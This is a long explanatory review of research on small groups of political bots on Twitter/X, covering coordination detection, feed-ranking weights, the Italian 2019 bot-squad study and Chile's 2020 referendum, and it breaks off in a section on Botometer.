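# Small groups of political bots on social media, and how far they can amplify content compared with ordinary users

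## What counts as coordinated inauthentic amplification, and how platforms count popularity

Political bots are social media accounts controlled wholly or partly by software and used to push political messages. Many write little themselves and mainly amplify what others have written by reposting it, liking it, replying to it or posting its hashtag, so that more people may see it. Governments, parties and hired contractors use bots, alongside fake accounts run by hand, to make organised activity look like spontaneous public support, a practice called astroturfing. Astroturfing can be part of an influence operation, which is researchers' term for an organised and usually covert effort to shape public debate.

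The best-known operations involved thousands of accounts, but researchers have also found much smaller groups. The term "bot squad" comes from a study of Italian Twitter in 2019, where it means a few bots that all retweet the same set of accounts. (Retweeting is sharing someone else's message with one's own followers. Twitter became X in 2023, and X calls it reposting.) A squad is tiny compared with the millions of people on a platform, which raises the question of whether it can have any effect.

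How far a group of bots can amplify content depends on whether one measures activity, visibility, engagement or change of opinion. Activity is what the accounts do, visibility is how many people's screens a message reaches, and engagement is the likes, reposts, replies and clicks it receives from real people or bots. A group of bots can produce ten thousand retweets that almost nobody sees, and a message can reach a million people without changing their opinions. Researchers know far more about activity than about opinion because retweets are public and easy to count.

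### Automated, deceptive, coordinated

Journalists often use "bot" for any account that seems fake. This conflates whether software runs the account, whether the account misleads people about who is behind it, and whether it coordinates with other accounts. Any one of these can be true without the others.

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote out the actions of Fox News's Twitter feed in order and found the repetitive pattern of automated posting. But the feed carries the broadcaster's name, so it does not deceive anyone.

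The Russian account TEN_GOP was meant to deceive. It posed as the voice of Tennessee Republicans, but paid staff in St Petersburg ran it. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that its behaviour switched abruptly between ordinary-looking and repetitive stretches, so it may have been partly automated, but a person using a false name could have done everything it did.

*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers for India's governing party, the BJP, coordinated their tweets during the 2019 election. They joined public WhatsApp groups, chose from shared lists of prewritten tweets and posted them from their personal accounts at an agreed time.

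Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The accounts need not be automated. The Indian volunteers are a borderline case, because they were real people using their own accounts, but people who saw the hashtag could not tell that organisers had scheduled it. Schlessinger and colleagues class these campaigns as astroturfing, which seems right for the hashtag but a little harsh for the individual volunteers. An organic account, by contrast, is one whose owner posts on their own behalf and takes no direction from a hidden organiser.

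Accounts can be partly or fully automated. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) distinguish autonomous bots from "cyborgs", which are bots assisted by people or people assisted by bots. Outsiders also often make mistakes when they try to tell bots from humans.

### How researchers infer coordination

Organisers rarely publish their plans, so researchers usually infer coordination from accounts that keep doing the same things at the same times. Independent people do this too, as when thousands of fans repost a singer's announcement in its first minute. Overlap is therefore evidence of coordination only when it exceeds what chance and the accounts' activity levels would produce. Researchers estimate that expected overlap with a null model, a randomised version of the data in which accounts stay as active as they were but act independently.

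*Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) identifies coordinated accounts on X by counting the posts that each pair of accounts reposted within 60 seconds of each other. It treats a pair as coordinated only if this happened at least twice and more often than independent activity could plausibly explain.

An invented example shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the null model. Suppose two accounts have reposted the same 100 posts, each at a random moment of the day on which the post appeared. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance that the two reposts of any one post fall within a minute of each other is about 2 in 1,440. The expected number of such coincidences over 100 posts is 0.14. Five would be very strong evidence, because under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, five or more would occur about four times in ten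 million. But suppose both owners look at their phones only between eight and nine in the evening. The chance per post rises to about 2 in 60 and the expected number to 3.3. Five or more coincidences would then occur roughly one time in four, so the same observation would be worthless as evidence. Toya and colleagues therefore measure the excess over a null model, to avoid false alarms from busy accounts and daily routines.

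Ariyarathne and colleagues compare accounts' behaviour over long periods. They write each account's history as a string of symbols (T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply, dots for long pauses), cut the string into segments and measure how much the segments differ. Accounts from the same campaign tend to change in very similar ways, which suggests that they are not independent. But the signal can be weak. In one Venezuelan and one Ugandan campaign, the campaign accounts' behaviour changed in much the same way as that of ordinary accounts discussing the same topics.

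None of this reveals intent. Toya and colleagues state that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between commercial spam, promotion, political manipulation and one enthusiastic individual. Somebody has to read the content to tell these apart, or obtain the organisers' messages, as researchers did with the Indian WhatsApp groups.

### A retweet network of six accounts

Suppose six accounts discuss an election: a politician, a journalist, two ordinary users named Anna and Ben, and two bots. The table shows how many of each author's posts each account retweeted. Nobody retweeted Ben or the bots, so they have no column.

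| Retweeter | Politician's posts | Journalist's posts | Anna's posts | Retweets given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Bot 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Anna | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Journalist | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Politician | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Retweets received** | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |

These 17 retweets form a retweet network, in which each account is a point and each retweet is an arrow from the author to the account that retweeted. A centrality is a number for how important a point's position is, and the two simplest are the totals in the last column and the last row. The bots gave the most retweets, six each, and received none, while the politician gave none and received ten. A claim that bots were "central" to a debate therefore means little unless we know which total it refers to.

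Without the bots, the politician would have two retweets instead of ten, the same number as the journalist. The two bots, out of six accounts, produced 12 of the 17 retweets and all of the politician's lead. The table doesn't show whether they brought the politician any extra readers.

Simple totals treat all retweeters alike. In the stricter sense, a hub is an account retweeted by many of the accounts that matter in the discussion. Finding one takes two steps. First, each retweeter gets a point for every author it retweets, so the bots, Anna and Ben get two each and the journalist gets one. Then each author gets the sum of its retweeters' points. The journalist scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, the politician 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, and Anna 2. The journalist now leads the politician by one point because Ben's retweet of the journalist counts for two, while the journalist's retweet of the politician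 counts for one. The full method repeats the two steps until the scores settle. Half of the journalist's eight points come from the bots, because the method counts any account that retweets all the prominent authors as one that matters, whether a person or a program runs it.

Real networks have thousands of points, and researchers usually start by dividing them into communities, which are sets of accounts that interact much more with one another than with other accounts.

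### Trending lists

A trending list is a platform's public list of topics whose volume is rising unusually fast. Twitter never published its exact method for choosing these topics and kept revising it. According to the company's 2017 description, quoted by Schlessinger and colleagues, the list depended on volume, "the diversity of people and tweets about a term" and organic increases "above the norm".

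A small group can exploit the comparison with a hashtag's usual volume. If a hashtag normally appears 20 times an hour, sixty accounts that each post it five times within ten minutes produce 300 appearances, far above the norm. The same 300 posts would add little to a hashtag that people already use 20,000 times an hour. Recency matters for the same reason, since a topic that has been popular all week has a higher norm to exceed. The diversity requirement makes amplification harder for the group. Sixty accounts should count for more than one account posting 300 times, so an organiser needs many accounts or volunteers. These figures are only illustrative, as Twitter did not disclose the threshold.

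A burst that passes the threshold can reach a large audience because everyone in a region sees the same list. Twitter showed this list to millions of people, including those who followed none of the accounts involved. Hashtags can trend even if the tweets are quickly deleted, as happened in Turkey, where attackers removed theirs within seconds. Instagram and TikTok also show users new and popular content, but they base it on each user's past activity, so a group has no single shared list to target.

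### Ranked feeds

A ranked feed is different for every user. X's "For You" feed is the best documented. X released code for its current system in January 2026 and added the working weights on 13 August.

The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from strangers. A model named Phoenix then predicts how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. X (2026) gives the formula that combines the predictions:

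Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Antipov (2026) lists the August weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while "not interested" had −43.2 and a report −234. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of reposting it, a 1% chance of replying and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the score is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.002, about 0.078. If the user does not follow the author, the system multiplies this by 0.75, giving 0.058.

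Each term in that sum is a prediction about one viewer. Some readers of the code thought the weights applied to counts of likes and reports, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X added a correction the next day. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code made with AI help, concludes from the use of predictions that no term in the formula depends on how many likes a post already has. Fifty bots that like a post therefore do not add fifty times 0.5 to its score.

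Early engagement can still matter indirectly. A repost can put the post in the feeds of the reposter's followers, although JOPR found that reposts take the same 0.75 discount as strangers' posts. X also attaches engagement counts to candidate posts but does not explain how the ranking uses them.

In the August code, the system could take one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, and lift it to about fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. An optional mode, off by default, would choose that post using estimates of its like rate, so a few fake likes could greatly improve a post's chance of being chosen. If 100 people have seen a post and two liked it, the rate is 2%. If five bots then view and like it, the rate rises to 7 in 105, or nearly 7%. The same five likes would barely change the rate for a post with 2,000 likes from 100,000 views.

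According to Antipov, X writes in its code comments that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and that it counts for ranking only if the post had appeared in that person's home feed. A crowd that follows a link from a group chat to report a post should therefore achieve little. If likes work the same way, a squad's likes would mostly get a post recommended to accounts that behave like the squad, but this is a guess because the comments concern negative reactions.

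The weights change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of a release from late November or early December 2026, Mick puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and of "not interested" at −55.72. The trial of new posts on strangers now extends to accounts with up to 50,000 followers, but only among people who read the post's language. Mick also found a rule, written but not activated, that would cut a post's score by 70% in the feeds of people who do not follow its author if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes. Bots that repost without liking could then trigger the cut on a post they were trying to promote. If a post had 100 likes and 5 reposts, for example, ten such bots would raise the ratio to 15 reposts per hundred likes.

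Reposts and likes may be starting to count for less in general. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced models that better predict how long people view content and whether they finish reading it, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) described the effect on feeds as uncertain.

### Changes at Twitter since 2022

Most of the published evidence on political bots concerns Twitter before 2023, largely because Twitter gave researchers far more access to its data than most other platforms did. For their Turkish data, Schlessinger and colleagues started with a live 1% sample of all tweets. They then searched for every surviving tweet with the planted hashtags and collected the follower networks of the people who took part.

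Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in 2023 the company ended the free data access that academics had relied on. Many researchers still use data collected before then. For example, in a 2026 paper, Ariyarathne and colleagues trained their bot detector on accounts that others had labelled by 2020.

The blue check mark used to show that Twitter had confirmed a prominent account's identity. It now comes with a paid subscription. The 2023 ranking code also multiplied subscribers' scores by two to four, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*. For a time, anyone running fake accounts could buy a badge and extra reach together. The adjustments JOPR traced in the August 2026 code include no such multiplier.

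The weight given to each reaction has also changed. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, relays a reading of the code in which a predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets in 2023. In August 2026 it counted as much as five. A finding about what fifty retweets achieved in 2019 applies to a ranking system that is no longer in use.

Large studies of X are still possible. Toya and colleagues collected about 4.43 billion reposts from April 2025 to March 2026 through X's data service. But their data include only posts classed as Japanese that drew at least 1,000 reactions, so they would miss a post that a small coordinated group pushed to only 200. The data also lack follower counts and any record of who saw each post.

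## Italy, 2019: bots shared by a group of political accounts

In August 2018 an Italian coastguard ship, the Diciotti, rescued almost 200 migrants off Lampedusa, and the government kept them from landing for ten days. Magistrates then investigated Matteo Salvini, the interior minister and leader of the right-wing Lega party, for kidnapping. On 19 February 2019 the Senate refused to let judges prosecute him, and the vote set off an intense argument on social media.

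Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2020), in *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, collected 1,082,029 tweets from 127,275 accounts between 23 January and 22 February 2019. Each tweet contained at least one of ten Italian keywords, such as the words for migrants, NGO and shipwreck. A program labelled 9,396 of the accounts, about 7%, as bots. It classified accounts only by their profiles, using their follower and tweet counts, their age, and whether they had a picture or a biography. Its makers had trained it on fake accounts bought from online sellers. It classified over 95% of the training accounts correctly, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy on new accounts.

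### How the filter works

The researchers built a network of accounts and tweets to filter out retweets that mean little, such as those by an account that retweets almost everything. An arrow runs from each account to every tweet it wrote, and from each tweet to every account that retweeted it. They then counted how many of each author's tweets each retweeter had shared, and kept a link between the two accounts only if that number was larger than a null model would produce.

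This null model holds three sets of totals fixed: how many tweets each account wrote, how many retweets each account made, and how many retweets each tweet received (its virality). It fixes them only on average, and many random networks would fit. The researchers choose the probabilities P of the possible networks so that the Shannon entropy, S = −Σ P ln P, is as large as the totals allow. Entropy measures uncertainty, so this choice assumes nothing about the network beyond the totals. The chance that a given account retweets a given tweet then has a simple form:

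Probability = x·y / (1 + x·y)

Here x measures how active the account is, and y measures how popular the tweet is. Suppose four tweets were each retweeted once, one by Anna and the other three by a bot. The tweets are equally popular, so each can have y = 1. Anna's x must then be 1/3, which gives her a 25% chance of retweeting each tweet and an average of one retweet in total. The bot's x must be 3, which gives it a 75% chance for each tweet and an average of three retweets in total. For a more popular tweet with y = 3, Anna's chance would be 50% and the bot's 90%.

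Authorship is easier to model because every tweet has exactly one author. The chance that a particular account wrote a particular tweet is just that account's share of all tweets. The appendices of the 2019 preprint, which has the same title, give the rest of the derivation. Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019) multiply the chance that one account wrote a tweet by the chance that the other retweeted it, and add up the products over all tweets. The retweeter's chances must sum to the number of retweets it really made, so the result is short:

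Expected overlap = (tweets by the author × retweets by the retweeter) / all tweets

If a politician wrote 100 of 10,000 tweets, an account that picked 50 of the 10,000 at random to retweet would be expected to retweet the politician 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 times. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of seven or more such retweets is about one in a million, and the probability of eight or more is about six in 100 million.

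The researchers had roughly 1.1 billion pairs of accounts to test. At the usual cut-off of 1%, chance alone could produce 11 million false links. They therefore used a standard correction, the false discovery rate, which tightens the cut-off until no more than about 1% of the accepted links should be false. For the Italian data, the cut-off came to about 3 in 10 million, so the account in the example would need to retweet at least eight of the politician's tweets.

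Larger datasets make the test easier to pass. With 500,000 tweets and everything else unchanged, the expected overlap would fall to 0.01, and three retweets would be enough. A significant link may therefore be based on only a few retweets.

The formula for expected overlap also leaves out the popularity of individual tweets, although both versions of the paper describe the filter as discounting virality. The filter corrects for how much an author tweets and how much an account retweets, but hardly at all for an author's fame. An author whose 100 tweets all went viral has the same expected overlap with a given retweeter as an author whose 100 tweets nobody noticed.

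### What survived

The filter kept 14,883 accounts and 34,302 links. Bots fell from about 7% of accounts to about 2.5%, or roughly 370 accounts. About 4% of the bots passed the filter, compared with about 12% of the other accounts. Caldarelli and colleagues conclude that few bots had a significant effect on the debate, although readers of the abstract could easily conclude the opposite.

They also grouped the accounts into communities by who retweeted whom. One community contained the governing parties (Lega and the Five Star Movement) and the rest of the right, another contained the centre-left Democratic Party, and a third contained NGOs, news media and left-wing politicians.

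Salvini had the highest hub score, which counts retweets from accounts that also retweet other prominent authors. Scores are scaled so that the highest is 1, and the runner-up had 0.49. The top 20 hubs all belonged to the community of the government and the right. The highest-ranked hub from outside it, the television news programme TgLa7, was 176th.

An account's rank by hub score can differ greatly from its rank by number of retweeters. The Italian branch of an NGO that helped migrants at sea had 1,104 significant retweeters, the fifth-highest number in the network. It ranked 452nd by hub score because its retweeters mostly did not retweet the other leading authors.

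### Two groups of shared bots

The main finding is that several hubs shared some of their bot "followers". In this study, a follower is an account whose retweets of an author are significant according to the filter. It need not follow the author on Twitter, and most people who do follow a politician never retweet enough to count.

In the largest group, 22 bots each retweeted at least two of 22 genuine accounts, which included nine of the ten strongest hubs. Among them were Salvini, the infrastructure minister Danilo Toninelli of the Five Star Movement, and Giorgia Meloni, who led the right-wing party Brothers of Italy and became prime minister in 2022. Others were the official Lega accounts and a news site backed by the neo-fascist party CasaPound. The researchers called such a set of bots a "bot squad" and believed they were the first to report one. Earlier studies had found stars, in which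 many bots surround one account.

A second, weaker group formed around TgLa7, several NGOs, journalists and small left-wing parties. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from percentages in the preprint.

| | Government and right | NGOs, media and left |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 22 | about 12 |
| Bots that retweeted at least two of them | 22 | about 7 |
| Bots that retweeted at least one of them | about 150 | about 46 |
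| Rank of the strongest hub | 1st (Salvini) | 176th (TgLa7) |

Accounts in both camps shared bots, but those on the right were far more prominent. Salvini's hub score was 362 times that of TgLa7. Even in the first group, about 128 of the 150 bots retweeted only one of the 22 accounts, so the squad of shared bots was a minority.

One right-wing account shared all its bots with both Salvini and Meloni. However, apart from those two politicians, no account in the top 20 had more than about nine bots.

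### Did the strongest hubs have more bots than expected?

According to the abstract, the strongest hubs have more bots among their followers than expected. The table of leading hubs contradicts this for all but two of them. Here are the first ten, with the number of bots worked out from the percentages:

| Account | Hub score | Significant retweeters | Bots among them | Bot share relative to average |
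|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matteo Salvini | 1.000 | 3,473 | about 80 | 1.06 |
| Journalist, CasaPound-backed site | 0.490 | 1,270 | about 4 | 0.14 |
| Journalist, CasaPound-backed site | 0.465 | 1,199 | about 5 | 0.19 |
| Giorgia Meloni | 0.427 | 1,303 | about 42 | 1.44 |
| Journalist, *Il Fatto Quotidiano* | 0.395 | 1,040 | about 5 | 0.22 |
| Unverified user with similar views | 0.326 | 809 | about 9 | 0.50 |
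| Unnamed | 0.300 | 775 | about 7 | 0.40 |
| Unnamed | 0.290 | 574 | about 1 | 0.08 |
| Unnamed | 0.282 | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Unnamed | 0.271 | 646 | about 2 | 0.14 |

None of the next ten hubs reaches the filtered network's average share of bots among retweeters either. Bots make up about 1.2% of the combined retweeters of the top 20 hubs, roughly half that average. Without Salvini and Meloni, the share is about 0.5%.

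Salvini had only about four more bots than an average account with 3,473 retweeters would have, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of nine. His excess also depends on which average is used. The table implies that about 2.2% of accounts in the filtered network were bots, whereas the text gives about 2.5%. Against the 2.5% figure, Salvini's 2.3% is slightly below average, and only Meloni is above it. Her excess of about 13 bots is harder to attribute to chance, but she is one case out of 20.

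The published version did not correct the claim in the abstract, and its table has the same values as the preprint's. According to the discussion sections of both versions, which are more accurate, the two politicians had a higher share of bots than the network as a whole, and other hubs had a lower share. The finding that accounts shared bots does not depend on the abstract's claim, but the claim makes bots look more important to the leading accounts than they were.

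### Would independent bots have overlapped anyway?

The filter tests each author and retweeter separately, so it does not test whether two authors share more bots than they would by chance. If each of the roughly 370 surviving bots had chosen whom to retweet independently, about nine (80 × 42 / 370) would have retweeted both Salvini and Meloni. The expected number would be higher if most bots stayed within one political camp. This estimate is rough, but it makes a total of 22 shared bots look less surprising.

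Hub scores add to the problem because they favour authors who share retweeters with other leading authors. People who like Salvini often like Meloni too. To show that the bots were unusual, we would want to compare their overlap with that of ordinary supporters, but the overlap matrix Caldarelli and colleagues published covers only bots.

Uncoordinated bots could also produce the pattern. Suppose several people who have never heard of one another each write a bot that retweets the most popular tweets containing the word *migranti*. These bots would all retweet the same famous politicians, and they would pass the filter because it does not correct for an author's fame. They would therefore look like a squad.

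Recent work on other influence operations gives further reason for caution. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tested four null models on 26 operations whose accounts were already known. For each type of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag, they estimated whether the group should be easy to detect from the data. Between 36% and 84% of cases counted as easy, depending on the null model. Their methods also found unusually dense groups almost everywhere, even where most of the accounts in them were ordinary. When they combined all types of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the group they found belonged to the operation.

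A null model that also controls for popular content does better in some cases but not in others. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) held fixed both the activity of accounts and the popularity of posts, hashtags and links. They then ranked accounts in nine known operations by how suspicious their overlaps were. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The best version averaged about 0.75. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the real participants.

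The best evidence that the Italian bots had something in common is their original tweets. They mostly retweeted, but 89% of their original tweets contained a link, and 97% of those links went to one website, voxnews.info, which two Italian fact-checking sites had blacklisted as a source of political disinformation. Independent bots might retweet the same minister, but they would be much less likely to promote the same obscure website almost exclusively.

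### Who ran the bots

Caldarelli and colleagues believe the squad was meant to make the hubs' tweets more visible, but they add that they "cannot make any claim about the mind and the strategy" behind it. Their caution seems right, because anyone can program a bot to retweet a politician without the politician's knowledge. The operator could have been a party, a volunteer or someone connected with the website. If it was someone connected with the website, the retweets of well-known politicians might have been mainly a way to make the accounts look like ordinary supporters, though this is speculation.

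Lega had certainly used automation before. On 23 January 2018, 154 accounts posted the same sentence praising Salvini's appearance on television within 74 seconds. DFRLab, a research group that tracks online manipulation, called these accounts "selfbots" in *#ElectionWatch* (2018). Many belonged to real supporters who had signed up to an app that posted from their accounts, and a few belonged to local Lega branches and a sympathetic radio station. Some users also wrote their own tweets about other things. On the eve of the December 2016 referendum, 156 accounts had similarly shared a picture calling for a "no" vote, and some of the same people took part both times.

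There are reasons to doubt that the selfbots were connected with the squad found a year later. The app promoted Salvini, whereas the squad also retweeted politicians from other parties. The program that labelled the 2019 bots used profile information, so it would probably have classed a real supporter's long-standing account with a photograph as genuine, even if an app did the tweeting. According to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, Facebook and then Twitter eventually blocked the app. If any selfbots were still active in 2019, they could be among the accounts labelled genuine.

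People can also behave like bots without automating their accounts. During the 2018 election campaign, Salvini ran a contest for supporters, which DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* series also covered. The first ten people to like a post earned 500 points each, and the next 90 earned 250 each. A researcher who saw the same accounts like every post within seconds might reasonably suspect automation, even though the accounts belonged to people competing for a prize.

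### How much reach the bots added

Retweets by 22 bots would have raised the hubs' retweet counts, but the study did not measure how many more people saw the tweets. Measuring that would require data on views, or at least on how many of the bots' followers were real people who did not already follow the politicians. A bot followed mostly by other bots adds few people to a tweet's audience.

About 80 of Salvini's 3,473 significant retweeters were bots. Without them, he would have kept almost 98% of these retweeters and would still have been the strongest hub by a wide margin. However, the table counts retweeters, not retweets. If the bots were much more active than the other accounts, they could have supplied more than 2% of his retweets.

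Caldarelli and colleagues note in the preprint that the 22 hubs rarely retweeted one another, with only three significant links among them. They infer that the hubs relied on the bots to spread their partners' messages. But rival politicians have other reasons not to retweet one another, and most of the accounts that did spread the messages were not bots.

*Brexit and Bots* (Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco, 2021), which shares an author with the Italian study, provides limited evidence from another election. It covers more than 10 million tweets containing the word "Brexit" from around the British election of December 2019. About 92% of the bots' retweets went to accounts that were neither bots nor later suspended, which fits the idea that bots amplify other people's messages. Ordinary users gave only 0.7% of their retweets to bots. This suggests that few people shared what the bots wrote, but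 it does not rule out an effect on reach. Twitter credited a retweet of a retweet to the original author, so someone who saw a politician's tweet through a bot's retweet and then retweeted it would not count as having retweeted the bot.

### Whether the finding held up

The Italian group looked for a squad again a year later. *Information Spreading and the Role of Automated Accounts on Twitter*, a book chapter by Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues that also covers the migration study, applies the same filter to almost 2.5 million Italian tweets about Covid-19 from 21 February to 10 March 2020. Bots made up 6% of accounts before filtering and 2.8% after, much as in 2019. Salvini and Meloni were again among the top five hubs, and four of the ten strongest hubs had already appeared in the migration study. But the first 500 hubs shared no bots, and the researchers found "no signs of a coherent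 squad".

They expected bots to become more active once the epidemic turned from a medical into a political issue. That may be correct, but the two studies also used different bot detectors. The Covid-19 study used Botometer, which considers an account's behaviour as well as its profile, and might have classified different accounts as bots. The squad could therefore have disappeared because of the topic, the detector or both.

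The right did not stand out for its bots during the first lockdown either. *Italian Twitter semantic network during the Covid-19 epidemic* (Mattei, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 1.5 million tweets from 23 March to 23 April 2020. The community around Lega and Brothers of Italy had the lowest share of bots, 4.1%, compared with 8.4% for the Democratic Party's. The community of the centre-right Forza Italia had the highest share, 21.9%, but only 430 members. The Lega and Brothers of Italy community still had the largest number of bots of any party community, because it was much larger than the others.

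Bots retweeted Meloni and Roberto Burioni, a virologist popular with the centre-left, more than anyone else, and so did users in general. Bots that simply retweet whoever is already popular would produce this result.

In the British data, Bruno and colleagues found groups of bots that retweeted significantly similar sets of hashtags, but these groups included only about 3% of the bots in the pro-Brexit and anti-Brexit communities and 12% of those in a community of Donald Trump's supporters. They found no pairs of bots whose links to websites were significantly similar, which makes the Italian squad's focus on voxnews.info look unusual.

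## Chile, 2020: few bots, and how uncertain it is which accounts are bots

On 25 October 2020, Chileans voted on whether to replace the constitution drafted under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. A referendum had been a main demand of the protests that broke out a year earlier. About 78% chose *apruebo* ("I approve") and 22% chose *rechazo* ("I reject").

Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates (2022), in *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!*, studied the argument on Twitter in the twelve weeks before the vote. They collected 2.3 million tweets from 251,000 accounts, roughly a tenth of Chile's Twitter users. Many people had put a hashtag such as #apruebo in their profile name, and the researchers trained a program on accounts like these to guess which side the rest were on. It placed 81% of accounts with *apruebo* and 17% with *rechazo*. This is close to the result of the vote, but some of the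 agreement may be luck because Twitter users are not a representative sample of voters.

Finding the bots was harder. The largest public dataset of labelled bots included only two accounts from the Chilean data, and both labels were wrong. One account belonged to a media outlet and the other to a right-wing politician. The researchers also distrusted ready-made detectors, which may work badly in languages other than English, so they looked for accounts that behaved unusually and then narrowed these down.

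### Three conditions for calling an account a bot

Their method, Isolation Forest, measures how easy it is to separate one account from all the others. It picks a feature at random, such as posts per day, and splits the accounts into two groups at a random value. It keeps splitting until the account is alone, and repeats the whole procedure many times. Unusual accounts end up alone after few splits. For example, if one account posts 1,000 times a day and all the others post between 1 and 50 times, a random split between 1 and 1,000 has a 95% chance of falling above 50, which isolates the busy account at once.

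The features included how much each account posted on the days it was active, how many accounts it followed per follower, its age, the number of digits in its username and whether it still had the default picture. Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates then called an account a bot if it met all of these conditions:

- It was among the 7.5% most unusual accounts.
- Its registration date was 8 August 2020 or later.
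- Its username contained more than four digits.

The 7.5% came from earlier research that found about that share of bots in datasets of similar size. The date was when the most unusual accounts began to lead the others in new registrations. A long string of digits may mean that software made up the name, whereas four digits or fewer could be a year. About 18,800 accounts met the first condition, but only about 1,660, or 0.66% of the total, met all three.

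Each condition has problems. The size of a dataset doesn't indicate how many bots are in it, so the 7.5% is close to arbitrary. Account age and digits in the username were already among the features, so the second and third conditions partly count the same evidence twice. Someone who joined Twitter that August to argue about the referendum could easily meet all three conditions, especially as Twitter generated usernames with strings of digits for people whose preferred name was taken. A bot registered in July could not qualify, however suspiciously it behaved. Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates suggest that 0.66% may be a lower bound because other studies found more bots, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

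### Labelled bots in every community

The accounts labelled as bots did not post unusually often. The researchers speculate that these accounts might have been active in short bursts, for instance to get a topic onto the trending list, but did not test this.

Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates looked for coordination in the retweet network, assuming that bots working together would end up in the same community. The main part of the network had 143,000 accounts in 118 communities. In 17 of these communities, the share of bots was more than one standard deviation above the average. Some of the 17 favoured a new constitution and some opposed it, but the opposing ones were larger. The 17 also tended to get many retweets, from both inside and outside the community. The researchers conclude that "small squads" of bots working with regular accounts may influence what people discuss. They call the pattern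 a sign of coordinated action whose effects are still unknown, although their introduction says that the bots' impact is much larger than their number.

Seventeen communities is about what one would expect without any coordination. In a normal distribution, 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the average, or about 19 of 118 communities. The paper also calls these communities "bot-dominated", which is misleading. Even if all 1,660 labelled accounts had been in them, each would have had fewer than 100 on average, while the average community in the network had about 1,200 members. Most of the retweets could have gone to popular politicians who happened to be in the same communities.

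Every community contained labelled bots, and the researchers admit that this probably indicates false positives, meaning real people whom the criteria labelled as bots. If the criteria had picked accounts at random, a community of 1,200 accounts would have contained about eight labelled bots on average, and almost every community of that size would have had some. Unrelated genuine bots could produce the same pattern. The pattern is evidence against most of the labelled accounts belonging to a few squads. The study did not test whether the labelled accounts retweeted the same authors, as the Italian researchers had done for their bots.

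The evidence that bots favoured *rechazo* is a little better, but it has another possible explanation. The most anomalous accounts leaned towards *rechazo* more than they did when the researchers shuffled the political labels at random. However, *rechazo* supporters posted more than their numbers would predict, and the anomaly score depends partly on posting activity. A very vocal minority of real people could therefore look anomalous.

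### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly people

Nobody reports having checked the 1,660 accounts by hand. If the criteria wrongly labelled one in 200 real people as bots, about 1,250 of the 1,660 would be real people.

The same problem affects every method of finding something rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people. It flags 950 bots, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 people. Of the 5,900 flagged accounts, 84% are people, and a researcher who counted all of them as bots would report 5.9% bots instead of 1%.

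The outcome depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of accounts that really are bots:

| Bots among 100,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | People as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 14,250 | 4,250 | 23% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged account is a bot:

P(bot | flagged) = P(bot) × P(flagged | bot) / P(flagged)

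In the last row this is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.059, or about 16%. The rule requires an existing estimate of the base rate, P(bot), which is often what researchers want to find out.

### Tests of Botometer

Much of the argument about false positives concerns Botometer, the detector used in the Italian Covid-19 study. Its builders describe it in the handbook chapter *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023). Early versions computed more than 1,000 features of an account and passed them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify the account as a bot or a human. The score was the share of trees that classified it as a bot. Many users wrongly took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the account was a bot. From version 3, the tool also gave the probability that an account was a bot, calculated with Bayes' rule and a base rate of 15%.

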